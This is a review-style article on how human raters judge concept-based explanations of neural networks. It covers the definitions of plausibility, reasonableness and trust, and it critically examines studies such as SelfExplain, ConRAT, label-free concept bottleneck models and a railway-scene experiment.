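# How people judge concept-based explanations: plausibility, reasonableness and trust

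## Concept-based explanations and testing them on people

A concept-based explanation accounts for a neural network's prediction in terms of concepts that people can recognise and name, such as objects, parts, textures, phrases or topics. If an image classifier labels a photograph "bedroom", the explanation might list "bed" and "blind", usually with a number for how much each one contributed. A heatmap, an older form of explanation, colours the regions of the picture that mattered, but viewers have to guess why they mattered. A list of named concepts is easier to read and to form an opinion about. Researchers have often tested concept-based explanations by showing them to people and asking whether they justify the prediction, whether one makes more sense than another, or how far people would trust the model.

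A network turns its input, layer by layer, into long lists of numbers called activations, and the last layer turns these into a score for each possible class. The activations have no names, and the methods below differ mainly in how they assign names to them.

### Where the concepts come from

One approach treats a concept as a direction in the space of a neural network's activations. Been Kim and colleagues published the best-known version, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), in 2018. The researcher runs pictures with and without a concept, such as stripes, through the network and fits a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept's vector points from the activations without stripes towards those with stripes. TCAV then measures how often, across pictures of a class such as zebra, a small step in that direction would raise the network's score for the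 class.

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, used a simpler method as their baseline. They ran the network on images in which people had already labelled the objects, then fitted a logistic regression (a statistical model that adds up weighted inputs) to reproduce the network's predictions from those labels alone. A penalty pushes most of the weights to zero, so the explanation includes only a few objects. The regression uses no information from inside the network, so its weights show only which objects tend to occur with which predictions.

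Both methods depend heavily on the labelled images, known as the probe dataset. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same scene classifier using two probe datasets, ADE20k and Pascal. For "bedroom", the five concepts with the largest weights were bed, cup, tapestry, lamp and blind with ADE20k, and bed, frame, wood, sofa and bedclothes with Pascal. The TCAV directions for 32 concepts were also almost unrelated between the two datasets. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged below 0.1. Someone who finds one of these lists convincing is therefore judging the probe dataset as well as the network.

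Labels are also expensive and cover only the concepts someone thought to label. Other methods search the activations for recurring patterns. One groups image patches that produce similar activations. Another trains a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to represent each set of activations as a sum of a few features from a large collection. Neither method supplies names, so a person or another model has to look at the examples that activate a pattern most strongly and propose a name, which may fit badly.

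With text, the concepts can come straight from the input. To explain why a classifier marked a restaurant review as negative, a method might pick out the phrases "waited an hour" and "cold soup" and give each a weight. Any reader can check that the phrases are in the review, but it is no easier than with pictures to tell whether the classifier relied on them.

All these methods start from a finished network. A concept bottleneck model instead scores a set of named concepts first and then computes its prediction from those scores alone. Early versions needed people to label the training images with every concept. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Das and colleagues (2023) used other models to do this work. They asked GPT-3, a language model from 2020, for the typical features of each class and filtered the answers. They then used CLIP, a model that scores how well a text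 matches a picture, as the reference for training a layer in which each unit tracks one concept. They discarded the concepts that this layer could not track well enough, then added a final layer with only 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class. Their model for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, has 4,505 concepts.

In a model of this kind, the weighted list shows the actual arithmetic of the last step. It doesn't explain the earlier steps, and Oikarinen and colleagues themselves call the network up to the concept layer mostly a black box.

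### From weights to contributions

TCAV produces a sensitivity measure for a whole class. Most of the other explanations are weighted sums, in which each concept has a weight for each class and an activation for each input:

contribution of a concept = its weight for the class × its activation

score for the class = a constant + the sum of all contributions

The opening example in Ramaswamy and colleagues' paper explains the prediction "bedroom" with 37 concepts. The list starts with +4.2 bed, −1.5 coffee-table, +1.3 sky and −1.3 sofa, and runs down to −0.1 flower. Each concept's activation is 1 if the object is in the picture and 0 if not. Suppose a photograph shows a bed, a windowpane, a blind, a cushion and a curtain, and nothing else on the list.

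| Concept | Weight | Activation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| bed | +4.2 | 1 | +4.2 |
| windowpane | +0.8 | 1 | +0.8 |
| blind | +0.7 | 1 | +0.7 |
| cushion | +0.4 | 1 | +0.4 |
| curtain | −0.3 | 1 | −0.3 |
| sofa | −1.3 | 0 | 0 |
| coffee-table | −1.5 | 0 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 5.8, excluding the constant, which the published example omits. If the room had a sofa and a coffee table, the sum would drop to 3.0. Either figure means little without the scores of the other classes for comparison. In the instructions Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote for their participants, a photograph with a building, sky, a person and a road scores 3.78 for "golf course" and 5.83 for "street", constants included, so the explanation points to "street".

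In concept bottleneck models, activations are not just 0 or 1. Oikarinen and colleagues rescale each concept's activations to average 0 over the training data, so a clearly absent concept gets a negative activation. Multiplying that by a negative weight gives a positive contribution. For example, a weight of −0.5 and an activation of −1.2 contribute +0.6. Their charts mark such cases with the word NOT. When their bird model recognised a red-headed woodpecker, "a red head" contributed most, but the absence of "a rosy breast" also raised the score.

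People rarely see every concept's contribution to a decision. In the ImageNet model, the top five concepts often account for 60–70% of a decision, according to Oikarinen and colleagues. In a version without the limit on non-zero weights, the top five account for a few per cent, although the two lists can look much the same.

### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) provides the usual classification of tests, which has three levels based on who takes part and how close the task is to real use.

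In application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real task, or part of it, with the help of the explanations. If the explanations are for doctors, doctors use them to make diagnoses, and the researcher checks whether the doctors catch more errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, which is how much explanations written by people help others do the same task. Such studies are slow and need experts, and they were rare in natural language processing when *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) surveyed the field.

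Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations on people using a simplified task. Lay participants can do the task, so larger samples are affordable, and the researcher can control conditions such as time pressure. Ideally the result depends only on the quality of the explanation, not on whether the prediction was correct. Nearly all studies of plausibility, reasonableness and trust in concept-based explanations are human-grounded.

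Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher computes a formal property, such as the number of non-zero weights, as a stand-in for quality. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the stand-in. The label-free model, for example, has 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class, but only testing can show whether a person can work with that many concepts. When Ramaswamy and colleagues asked people to tick the concepts they could see in a photograph, the share they found fell from 72% with a list of 8 concepts to 57% with a list of 32.

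Some later authors merge the first two levels. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) contrast all human-grounded evaluation with functional metrics. They found 362 publications on functional metrics and sorted them into 41 groups.

### What raters see

The people who judge explanations in these studies, here called raters, may be crowd workers, students or experts. The studies also differ considerably in what they show raters.

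In a rating task, the rater sees one item and scores it on a scale. To have raters judge single concepts, Oikarinen and colleagues showed them the ten images that most strongly activated a unit, together with the name of its concept, and asked how strongly they agreed that the name matched the images, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). To rate a whole explanation, the rater would see the input, the prediction and the list of concepts, and answer a question such as whether the list justifies the prediction or how much trust it inspires.

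In a choice task, or pairwise preference, a rater compares two explanations of the same prediction. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe it as a quantitative version of a basic test of face validity. In the task used by Oikarinen and colleagues, raters saw an image and two lists of five concept names, each a word or short phrase. They said whether one list was slightly or clearly more reasonable or both were equally reasonable, and explained why. The lists left out the sizes of the contributions and every concept with a negative weight or activation, so raters could only compare the names with the image.

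Forward simulation asks for a prediction instead of an opinion: given an input and an explanation, what will the model output? Ramaswamy and colleagues gave their participants a photograph, a checklist of concepts and the weighted lists for four classes, which appeared under letters instead of names. As participants ticked the concepts they saw, the four scores changed on the screen, and they then chose the class they thought the model had predicted. This has a right answer, namely the model's actual output, even where the model was wrong about the photograph. (Participants with lists of eight concepts got about 65% right, against 60% for those who saw only example photographs.)

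Doshi-Velez and Kim also list counterfactual simulation, in which people say what would have to change in the input for the model to give a different output. Their list does not include rating. They count intruder detection as a form of forward simulation. When this task is used to test a concept, raters see several examples that belong to the concept and one that does not, and try to find the odd one out.

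Inter-rater agreement is how much people who judge the same item agree beyond what would be expected by chance, and Fleiss' kappa is a common measure of it. An LLM judge is a large language model that rates explanations in place of people.

### Plausibility, faithfulness and trust

Plausibility is how convincing people find an explanation as a justification of the prediction, although authors use the word in different senses. Reasonableness is a similar concept, which is whether the reasons look to people like good reasons for the prediction. Researchers usually judge it by comparing two explanations.

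Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects the computation that produced the prediction. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that faithfulness and plausibility need not go together, as the bedroom list illustrates. "Bed" is a highly plausible reason, but the classifier might be responding to soft lighting that accompanies beds. "Sky" at +1.3 looks odd for an indoor scene but may still describe the classifier's behaviour accurately. A rater who sees such an odd entry cannot tell from the list whether the classifier is behaving oddly or the explanation method has failed.

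Reported trust, reliance and warranted trust are best kept separate. Reported trust is the rating a person gives on a scale, while reliance is behavior, such as accepting the model's answer. Trust is warranted only if it results from the model's actual trustworthiness and rises and falls with it. Doshi-Velez and Kim wrote that trusted systems "have the confidence of human users", which leaves open whether the system deserves that confidence.

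### How often anyone asks people

Papers on explainable AI do not often test explanations with people, though the figure depends a great deal on how one counts. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched the Scopus database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Of these, 253 had words in the title or abstract that suggested a test with people. The team read them, set aside 16 as off topic, and found a study with people in 128, which is 54% of the relevant papers they read and 0.7% of the whole collection.

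The 0.7% figure is probably too low. The search used phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human experiment" but not "user study" or "human study", so it would have missed the paper by Ramaswamy and colleagues, who tested 125 people and refer to "human studies" in their abstract. Suh and colleagues anticipate this objection and note that even a share ten times higher would be only 7%. They also cite an earlier review of 300 papers from leading conferences, which found that one in five included an evaluation with users, so the share clearly depends on which papers are reviewed.

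A newer count is a better guide to machine-learning research. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined 617 explainability papers from three leading conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) in 2023 and 2024. About 11% included a user study, while 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness. Concept-based explanations, a category that included sparse autoencoders, were the most common topic at 31%. The percentages are approximate because they used a language model to classify the papers and checked only 25 of its answers by hand, agreeing with 88%. The count excluded conferences on human–computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

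The existing studies vary in quality. Of the 128 that Suh and colleagues found, 13 did not report how many people took part. In many, researchers asked participants little more than whether an explanation was "explainable", or had them compare the new method with an obviously worse one. Practice outside the published papers looks similar. Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project that used explanations. Twenty had wanted to enhance trust, and four had run a user study.

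## Plausibility: whether an explanation seems to justify the prediction

Researchers who study explanations use "plausibility" in at least four senses, not counting its occasional use for intruder tests. An explanation can be plausible in one sense and implausible in another, so a report that people found an explanation plausible means little unless we know what the researchers asked them.

### Four meanings of the word

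In its broadest sense, plausibility means that people find an explanation convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg define it this way in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) and distinguish it from faithfulness. They treat plausibility as a synonym for persuasiveness, a term they trace to Herman's *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (2017).

The two ideas differ slightly, however. Herman contrasts descriptive explanations, which match the model as closely as their format allows, with persuasive ones, which give up some accuracy to suit the reader. Suppose a researcher approximates a network with a decision tree 40 levels deep. Nobody could follow it, so the researcher removes everything below level 10, which turns a descriptive explanation into a persuasive one. By this definition, a persuasive explanation is always less accurate than it could have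 been. Plausibility in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense depends only on how people react, so a fully accurate explanation can also be plausible.

Plausibility can also mean agreement with what a person already believes. In *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine*, Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2022) call an explanation plausible to the degree that it agrees with the user's understanding of how the model works. The same explanation can therefore be plausible to an engineer but not to a doctor. In *Rubrik's Cube*, a scoring guide for written explanations, Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues (2025) ask instead whether the evidence in the explanation is consistent with human reasoning.

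Beliefs about the model and beliefs about the world can lead to opposite judgments of an explanation. In a well-known example, a classifier detects huskies by the snow in the picture. Someone who knows that classifiers often learn backgrounds might believe that "snow" explains the answer "husky", and still think it a bad reason to call a dog a husky. Herman also warns that people's beliefs may be wrong. If users misunderstand the task, explanations that match their misunderstanding will score better in tests with people, even where they describe the model less well.

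Researchers can also measure plausibility without showing anyone the explanation. People mark the words or image regions they consider important for the right answer, and the researchers calculate how much the explanation overlaps with those marks. Suppose annotators mark 25 words of a review, and the explanation selects 20 words, including 10 of the marked ones. Precision, the share of selected words that people also marked, is 50%. Recall, the share of marked words that the explanation selected, is 40%. The F1 score, which combines the two, is about 44%.

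*Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning*, a 2019 survey, calls plausibility "persuasibility". For uncontentious tasks such as object detection, the survey recommends comparing explanations with what people mark as important in the input. In complicated tasks, different groups may mark different things. The marks also reflect what people think a model should use, so an explanation of a mistaken prediction may score badly simply because the model used something else.

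Finally, "plausible" can mean that a person might have given the explanation. This meaning comes from research on a video game and led to two of the questions that researchers later asked people about concepts.

### From a video game to survey questions

In *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) asked people to play Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog has to cross a busy road and a river, and to explain each move aloud. The game paused for 10 seconds after every move, software transcribed the explanation, and the players could correct the transcript. The researchers then trained a network to generate similar explanations from the state of the game and the latest move.

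Ehsan and colleagues used this network to explain the moves of a program that played the game. For a move to the right, one version produced an explanation that began "I had cars to the left and in front of me". This sounds like something a player would say, but the program had not reasoned in words. They acknowledge that such rationales don't necessarily reveal how the program made its decision. They wanted the network to produce what a person might have said in the same position, and would count its rationales as plausible if people strongly preferred them to a simpler generator's.

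People rated the rationales on four qualities: confidence, human-likeness, adequate justification and understandability. Some of these came from research on technology acceptance, which studies why people adopt new tools. The ratings therefore measure how people respond to an explanation. A high score for adequate justification shows that people found the reasons satisfactory, but the program may not have used those reasons to make its prediction.

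In *SELFEXPLAIN*, Rajagopal, Balachandran and colleagues (2021) adopted adequate justification and understandability as criteria for evaluating concept-based explanations of text. They described plausibility as how people would perceive the explanations if humans had written them, but they left out human-likeness, the one criterion that measures this directly. Leaving it out makes sense for lists of phrases, which don't sound like speech, but it means that their results are closer to plausibility in the broad sense, that people find the explanation convincing.

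### How SelfExplain produces its phrases

SelfExplain is a text classifier with two extra layers that produce explanations. A parser splits each sentence into its grammatical phrases, and these are the concepts. One of the layers, which Rajagopal and colleagues call local, scores every phrase in the sentence:

relevance of a phrase = probability of the predicted label for the whole sentence − probability of that label without the phrase's contribution

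If a sentence gets a probability of 0.95 for "positive" and 0.60 without the contribution of "utterly charming", that phrase scores 0.35. The layer estimates the 0.60 by subtracting activations inside the network, rather than deleting the words and running the sentence again.

The other layer, which Rajagopal and colleagues call global, searches the training data for phrases whose activations are most similar to those of the whole sentence. For a sentence about good soup, it might return "great food" and "excellent taste". They call these phrases the most influential concepts, but the ranking measures similarity and doesn't show that the classifier would have answered differently if it had been trained without them.

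Adding explanations did not reduce accuracy on film reviews. The version that Rajagopal and colleagues later tested on people classified 94.6% of the sentences correctly, compared with 93.4% for the same network without the extra layers.

### What the raters preferred

Fourteen graduate students in computer science judged explanations for 50 sentences from film reviews. They compared SelfExplain with two established methods, saliency and influence functions. Saliency scores each word in a sentence by how sensitive the prediction is to that word. Influence functions estimate which training examples contributed most to the prediction. The students saw each sentence with its true label, the predicted label and the explanations, which were shuffled and shown without method names.

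Rajagopal and colleagues asked whether the explanation adequately justified the model's prediction, and SelfExplain had a gain of 32% over the other methods. When the students picked the explanation they found more understandable, SelfExplain had a gain of 29% over the better of the two other methods. Both results are based on the percentage of samples, but the authors don't specify whether the gains are relative or in percentage points.

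The students also rated how much trust each explanation instilled in them, from 1 to 5. SelfExplain had the highest mean rating, although the paper gives the means only in a chart. These ratings measure reported trust, so they don't show whether the classifier deserved it. The paper also doesn't report how much the students agreed with one another.

The students had a fairly clear preference for SelfExplain, but the reason for it is uncertain. A phrase such as "utterly charming" is easier to read than separately highlighted words, so the students may have liked the format more than the choice of words. SelfExplain also drew phrases from both the sentence and the training data, while each rival used only one of these. The students gave lower marks to explanations that seemed incomplete, which would have favoured SelfExplain because it showed more. A fairer test would have presented the same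 number of phrases for every method.

### What the true label does to the question

Showing raters the true label changes what they have to judge. When the true and predicted labels are both "positive", a rater can answer the question about justification by asking why the review is positive. "Utterly charming" is a good answer to that, so the rater doesn't need to think about the classifier.

Nearly all the judgements were probably of this kind, since a classifier with 94.6% accuracy would get about three of 50 typical sentences wrong. The students would have known that those three predictions were mistakes, and they could reasonably have read the question in several ways. Some might have asked whether the phrases would support the wrong label, and others whether the phrases showed how the classifier went wrong. Others might have rejected any justification for a wrong answer. Rajagopal and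 colleagues report a single gain for all sentences, so readers can't tell how the students rated the explanations for mistakes.

Hiding the true label would not have fully solved the problem, because most people can tell whether a film review is favourable. Reporting results separately for correct and incorrect predictions would have been more useful, provided the sample contained enough mistakes for a meaningful comparison.

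Rajagopal and colleagues did include more mistakes in a separate, very small test of prediction. Three judges looked at 16 sentences and predicted the classifier's output, with and without the explanation. Half of the outputs were wrong, with four true positives, four true negatives, four false positives and four false negatives. The judges' ability to predict the output improved by an average of 22% with the explanations.

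This is better evidence than the ratings are that the phrases carry information about the classifier's output, but it is weaker evidence that the judges understood the classifier. In another experiment, a separate classifier given only the global phrases predicted the sentiment correctly 93% of the time, compared with 90% for the full text. Judges may therefore be able to infer the answer from the tone of the phrases. A judge who sees glowing phrases next to a lukewarm sentence can guess "positive" without knowing how the classifier reached that prediction.

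### ConRAT: guessing what an excerpt is about

In *Rationalization through Concepts*, Antognini and Faltings (2021) also tested concepts on people, but didn't ask for their opinions. Their model, ConRAT, selects several short excerpts from a review, each representing a concept. It leaves out the concepts it classes as absent and computes its prediction as a weighted sum over the rest. They trained it on beer reviews using only the overall rating, then matched its excerpts by hand to the five aspects the reviewers had discussed: appearance, aroma, palate, taste and overall impression.

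Crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk saw one excerpt at a time, without the rest of the review, and guessed which aspect it was about and whether the opinion was positive or negative. They succeeded only if both guesses were right, so random guessing would succeed 10% of the time. The main comparison used 100 reviews for each combination of five aspects, five methods and two excerpt lengths, or 5,000 samples in all. ConRAT had the highest success rate, followed by InvRAT, which needs separate training for each aspect. Workers made the most mistakes on aroma and palate, perhaps because they confused them with taste.

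Antognini and Faltings call this a test of understandability, as Rajagopal and colleagues called theirs, but the tasks have little in common. Rajagopal's students picked the explanation they found more understandable, and they may have been wrong about having understood it. In the ConRAT study, researchers could count the crowd workers' errors, such as taking a sentence about aroma for one about taste. The right answer, however, was the true aspect and sentiment of the review, not the model's prediction. The workers never saw a prediction, so they couldn't judge whether the excerpt justified one. Any method that picks clear, self-contained sentences would do well on this test.

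Antognini and Faltings also measured the overlap between the excerpts and the passages people marked in 994 beer reviews. With 20-word excerpts, ConRAT's F1 score was 44.9% on average, compared with 34.8% for InvRAT. With 10-word excerpts, ConRAT's score fell to 28.0%. Precision hardly changed, but recall halved because shorter excerpts cannot cover as much of the marked text. The score therefore depends a good deal on the excerpt length, which the researchers chose in advance.

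Overlap with human reasons is also no guide to how often a model is right. In a second dataset, of reviews of electronics, Antognini and Faltings used the text that reviewers had written after "pros:" and "cons:" as the human reasons. They compared ConRAT with four older methods that select a single passage:

| Method | Accuracy of predictions | Overlap with human reasons (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| RNP | 75.5% | 23.8% |
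| Intro-3P | 75.2% | 16.2% |
| InvRAT | 71.5% | 32.4% |
| RNP-3P | 70.0% | 36.0% |
| ConRAT, one concept | 75.5% | 41.3% |

Among the older methods, the two most accurate had the least overlap with the reviewers' reasons. ConRAT did well on both accuracy and overlap, so the two need not conflict, but neither measure can replace the other.

### Good reasons for a wrong prediction

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a furniture shop "bedroom" and lists "bed" and "lamp" as its reasons. Both objects are in the picture and are good reasons to think of a bedroom, but the prediction is wrong.

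Whether this explanation is plausible depends on how plausibility is defined. Rizzo and colleagues quote a later definition by Jacovi and Goldberg, under which an explanation can be convincing whether or not the model was correct. The list would be plausible under that definition. It would probably not match human marks well, because people explaining the right answer would have marked the price tags and the rows of identical beds. A rater who has seen the true label could judge the list plausible or implausible.

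In *HIVE* (2021), which tested visual explanations of image classifiers with people, participants found 60% of the explanations for incorrect predictions convincing. These explanations were not lists of named concepts, so the figure may be different for those, but there is no obvious reason why naming the concepts would solve the problem. *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations* (2024) points out that people can write explanations even for incorrect labels.

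I would not conclude that raters should mark down every explanation of a mistake.

 

"Bed" and "lamp" may be exactly what the classifier responded to, and a developer who wants to correct it needs to know that. But the explanation becomes a problem when people take good reasons as a sign that the prediction is right.

### Odd reasons that may be true of the model

Conversely, an explanation can look wrong but describe the classifier accurately. Several of Rajagopal and colleagues' own examples may be such cases. One review calls a film "corny, schmaltzy and predictable" but still heart-warming. SelfExplain classified the sentence as positive, and its top local phrases included "corny" and "schmaltzy". It classified a sentence about the lack of a "compelling or comprehensible narrative" as negative, and one of the top phrases was "comprehensible".

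These are absurd as reasons, and a rater who wants a justification should reject them. They could still accurately describe how the classifier works. Reviewers may often write "corny" just before they admit they enjoyed a film, and a classifier could learn that pattern. Or the explanation method may be at fault, as with "sky" in the bedroom list.

Deleting a phrase gives some indication of whether the classifier relied on it. Rajagopal and colleagues removed the top local phrases from 50 sentences, and the classifier's accuracy dropped by about 14%. When people judged the same shortened sentences, their accuracy dropped by 7%. The phrases evidently mattered to the classifier, perhaps more than they did to people, although the researchers don't report the effect of removing random phrases.

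In one example, a sentence begins "the emotions are raw" and goes on to praise the film's effect on anyone with a family trauma. Removing the words "the emotions" changed the prediction from positive to negative, even though few people would accept those words as an adequate justification for calling a review positive.

Some of the global phrases are stranger. For the sentence "very bad", SelfExplain returned "held my interest" and "intriguing, observant" from the training data. A low plausibility rating here would be a useful warning that something is wrong.

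### Generalisation or misrepresentation: the railway experiment

Both of these cases involve a single list of reasons, but a concept is also supposed to cover many examples that differ in their details. *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (Müller, 2025) tested whether people recognise this generality and can tell a concept that leaves out unimportant details from one that gets them wrong.

Thirty-three people from a university's participant pool looked at 60 photographs of people near railway tracks. For each photograph, they saw a decision, "dangerous" or "not dangerous", and said whether they agreed. They then saw a concept, five snippets from other photographs that supposedly showed what an AI had seen, and rated from 0 to 100 how well the AI had done its job. There was no real AI, and Müller assembled all the concepts by hand to control how they differed from the photograph.

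The table shows the five types of concept, using a photograph of someone walking on the tracks as the example. The last two columns average the published means for "dangerous" and "not dangerous" decisions.

| Type of concept | What the snippets show | Mean rating | When raters agreed with the decision | When they disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | people walking on tracks | 62.8 | 89 | 37 |
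| Generalisation | people doing various things on tracks | 54.8 | 77 | 32 |
| Wrong action | people standing on tracks | 56.6 | 78 | 35 |
| Wrong relation | people walking, in varying positions relative to the tracks | 39.9 | 57 | 22 |
| Irrelevant | people in similar clothes, with no tracks | 31.9 | 47 | 16 |

Participants rated generalisations below precise concepts, although Müller had expected the two to do equally well. Müller had also expected generalisations to do better than wrong actions, but the small difference between them was not statistically significant. Participants did object strongly when the snippets no longer showed the relation to the tracks, which is what makes the situation dangerous.

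One explanation is that participants paid little attention to the actions. When they named the generalisation concepts in their own words, 94% of the names mentioned the relation to the tracks and only 37% mentioned an action. Some also complained that the snippets were too varied, and nobody complained that a concept was too precise, so participants may have assumed that the AI's job was to find pictures as similar as possible. Müller also suggests that the precise concepts were already general enough, since they showed different people in different places.

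The participants' indifference to wrong actions may be reasonable, since someone standing on the tracks is in danger just as someone walking on them is. It is more worrying that participants did not rate generalisations higher for keeping the important feature while varying the rest. A developer who chose concepts by such ratings would favour those that closely match the photograph over those that capture a broader idea.

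People's view of a decision also strongly affected how they rated its explanation. When participants disagreed with the decision, even a precise concept averaged only 37, lower than an irrelevant one when they agreed. This was partly because the question asked about the AI's performance as a whole, and the instructions let participants weigh the decision and the concept as they liked. Participants still considered the concept when they disagreed, since their ratings varied with the type of concept.

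The experiment did not include a concept with a consistently wrong relation to the tracks, such as five people who all stand safely on a platform, so it cannot show whether people would distinguish a generalisation from a consistent mistake about something important. Müller suggests that naming a concept with a phrase such as "being on tracks" would make it easier to see what varied snippets have in common, but the participants had only the pictures.

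## Reasonableness: asking which of two explanations makes more sense

Researchers usually test whether an explanation seems to give good reasons for a prediction by showing raters two explanations and asking which is more reasonable. Suppose one explanation of "bedroom" lists bed, blind and cushion, and another lists bed, sky and road. Most people would choose the first, and they could do so without knowing how the classifier works.

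Reasonableness is narrower than plausibility. An explanation can convince people because it is fluent, detailed or well laid out, but its reasonableness depends on the reasons it gives. A reasonable explanation can also fail to convince. A curtain and a windowpane count in favour of "bedroom", but most rooms have both, so few people would find them enough to justify the label. Reasonableness and plausibility are harder to separate in an experiment than in theory, because a rater who finds one list more convincing will probably call it more reasonable too.

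Reasons can be good even when the prediction is wrong, as with the furniture shop labelled "bedroom". Raters find it hard to ignore a mistake, though, so researchers often leave out incorrect predictions when they want raters to judge only the reasons.

Comparing two explanations is easier than scoring one, since raters don't have to decide what 4 out of 5 means. But a method may win most comparisons either because its explanations are good or because the others are bad, so the result depends heavily on what the researchers compared it with.

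### Early comparisons: film reviews and toothpaste

In *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019) asked people to compare explanations made of whole sentences. They trained two classifiers to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. Both give each sentence a weight and base the classification on the weighted sum. One learned its weights from 1,800 reviews in which people had marked the sentences that supported the verdict, and the other learned from the same reviews without the marks.

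Strout and colleagues showed crowd workers two copies of a review, along with its classification. Each copy highlighted the three sentences with the largest weights in one of two classifiers. The workers chose the copy whose highlighted sentences better supported the classification, or said they were equal. The study used only the 166 of 200 reviews that both classifiers got right. It excluded workers who failed a question with a known answer, and counted the majority verdict for each review.

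The workers thought the explanation from the classifier trained on people's marks made more sense for 43% of the reviews, preferred the other classifier's explanation for 20%, and judged the rest equal. This is to be expected, because the first classifier had learned to pick the kind of sentence that people mark as a reason. For one favourable review, its top sentence called the performances "absolutely breathtaking", while the other classifier's top sentence described New York society. The sentence about New York society is a poor reason to call a review favourable, but it may have influenced that classifier just as much.

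Strout and colleagues also compared the classifier that had no marks with three sentences picked at random. It won on 57% of the reviews and lost on 16%. Workers therefore thought the random sentences were at least as good on 43% of the reviews, which helps show how demanding the task was.

In *Generating Commonsense Explanation by Extracting Bridge Concepts from Reasoning Paths*, Ji, Ke and colleagues (2020) scored "reasonability" as a win, tie or loss. Their system explains why a statement defies common sense. Given "He eats his chips with toothpaste", it searched a database of everyday knowledge for linking ideas such as "tooth" and "use", then wrote "Toothpaste is used to clean teeth." GPT-2, a 2019 language model they had trained on the same task, wrote "Toothpaste is not edible."

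Five annotators compared 100 pairs of such sentences. On reasonability, they preferred the new system to GPT-2 in 40% of judgements and GPT-2 in 27%. Against an older type of network, they preferred the new system in 86% and the older network in 4%, so the result again depends heavily on which system is used for comparison. The annotators judged fluency and informativeness separately, so they could credit good writing without counting it towards reasonability. This helps in cases like the toothpaste example, where both sentences are reasonable and differ mainly in how informative they are.

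The annotators agreed moderately about reasonability, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.429, and less about fluency, at 0.245. They could check each sentence against common knowledge about toothpaste. Each sentence was the system's answer rather than an explanation of a prediction. An explanation of a classifier's prediction is also a claim about the classifier, and raters can't check that claim against common knowledge.

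### Do the names fit the units?

Oikarinen and colleagues tested their label-free concept bottleneck model on people in 2023. The study appears in an appendix that they added after the conference's deadline for final versions, and they say it is not part of the official paper.

A list of names can look reasonable and still mislead people if the names don't match what the units respond to. For example, a unit called "a steering wheel" might respond to any round object. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore checked the names before they compared whole explanations.

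Three crowd workers rated each of the model's 4,505 named units on how well its name matched the ten images that activated it most. The researchers compared these units with 2,048 units in ResNet-50, the ordinary image classifier on which they had built their model. The ResNet-50 units had no names, so the researchers named them with CLIP-Dissect, an automatic method that looks for the description best matching what a unit responds to.

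| Rating of the name | Concept bottleneck units | ResNet-50 units |
|---|---|---|
| 5, strongly agree | 32.8% | 26.0% |
| 4, agree | 43.6% | 39.2% |
| 3, neither | 10.1% | 14.7% |
| 2, disagree | 9.2% | 13.9% |
| 1, strongly disagree | 4.3% | 6.2% |
| Mean | 3.91 | 3.65 |

The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, given nearly 20,000 ratings in all, but it is modest. Some of it may come from selection, because Oikarinen and colleagues had already discarded concepts that their model tracked poorly but kept every unit in that layer of ResNet-50.

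Workers disagreed with the names of the concept bottleneck units in 13.5% of ratings. An explanation includes several names, so a rater is more likely to reject at least one of them. With five concepts chosen at random, the chance would be about even. This is only a rough guide, because the concepts in real explanations aren't chosen at random.

Four authors also rated 100 units from each model without knowing which model each unit came from. They were stricter than the workers, with means of 3.66 for the concept bottleneck model and 3.30 for ResNet-50, but reached the same overall verdict. All these ratings were based only on the ten images that activated each unit most strongly. A name that fits those images may fit badly when the unit is only moderately active, as it may be in many of the decisions it contributes to.

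### Which list is more reasonable?

In the main comparison, workers saw two lists of five concept names and either chose the more reasonable one or called them equal. Oikarinen and colleagues compared their model with three others, which differ from it in two ways.

The label-free model was compared with a dense ResNet-50, a sparse ResNet-50 and a dense version of the label-free model. The models differ in whether the final layer uses named concepts or the ordinary units of ResNet-50, which CLIP-Dissect named afterwards. They also differ in whether that layer is sparse, with few non-zero weights as in the label-free model, or dense, so that every unit can contribute.

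The researchers randomly picked 350 images that all four models had classified correctly. Three workers judged each comparison, giving 3,150 judgements. Workers found the label-free model's list slightly or clearly more reasonable in 64.2% of the comparisons with the dense ResNet-50 and 65.2% of those with the sparse one.

Many of the answers were careless. Some workers said that the two lists were equally reasonable and then ticked a reason why one was better. Oikarinen and colleagues removed all responses from workers who had contradicted themselves at least once. The label-free model's share then rose to 74.4% against the dense ResNet-50 and 78.8% against the sparse one.

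Removing careless answers makes sense because they tend to hide a real preference, but this filter may not have been neutral. The researchers introduced it after noticing how noisy the responses were, and their example of a contradiction can only happen when a worker chooses "equal". If most of the contradictions were of this kind, the filter mainly removed people who sometimes chose "equal", and this alone would have raised the share of wins. The unfiltered figures are therefore safer to quote.

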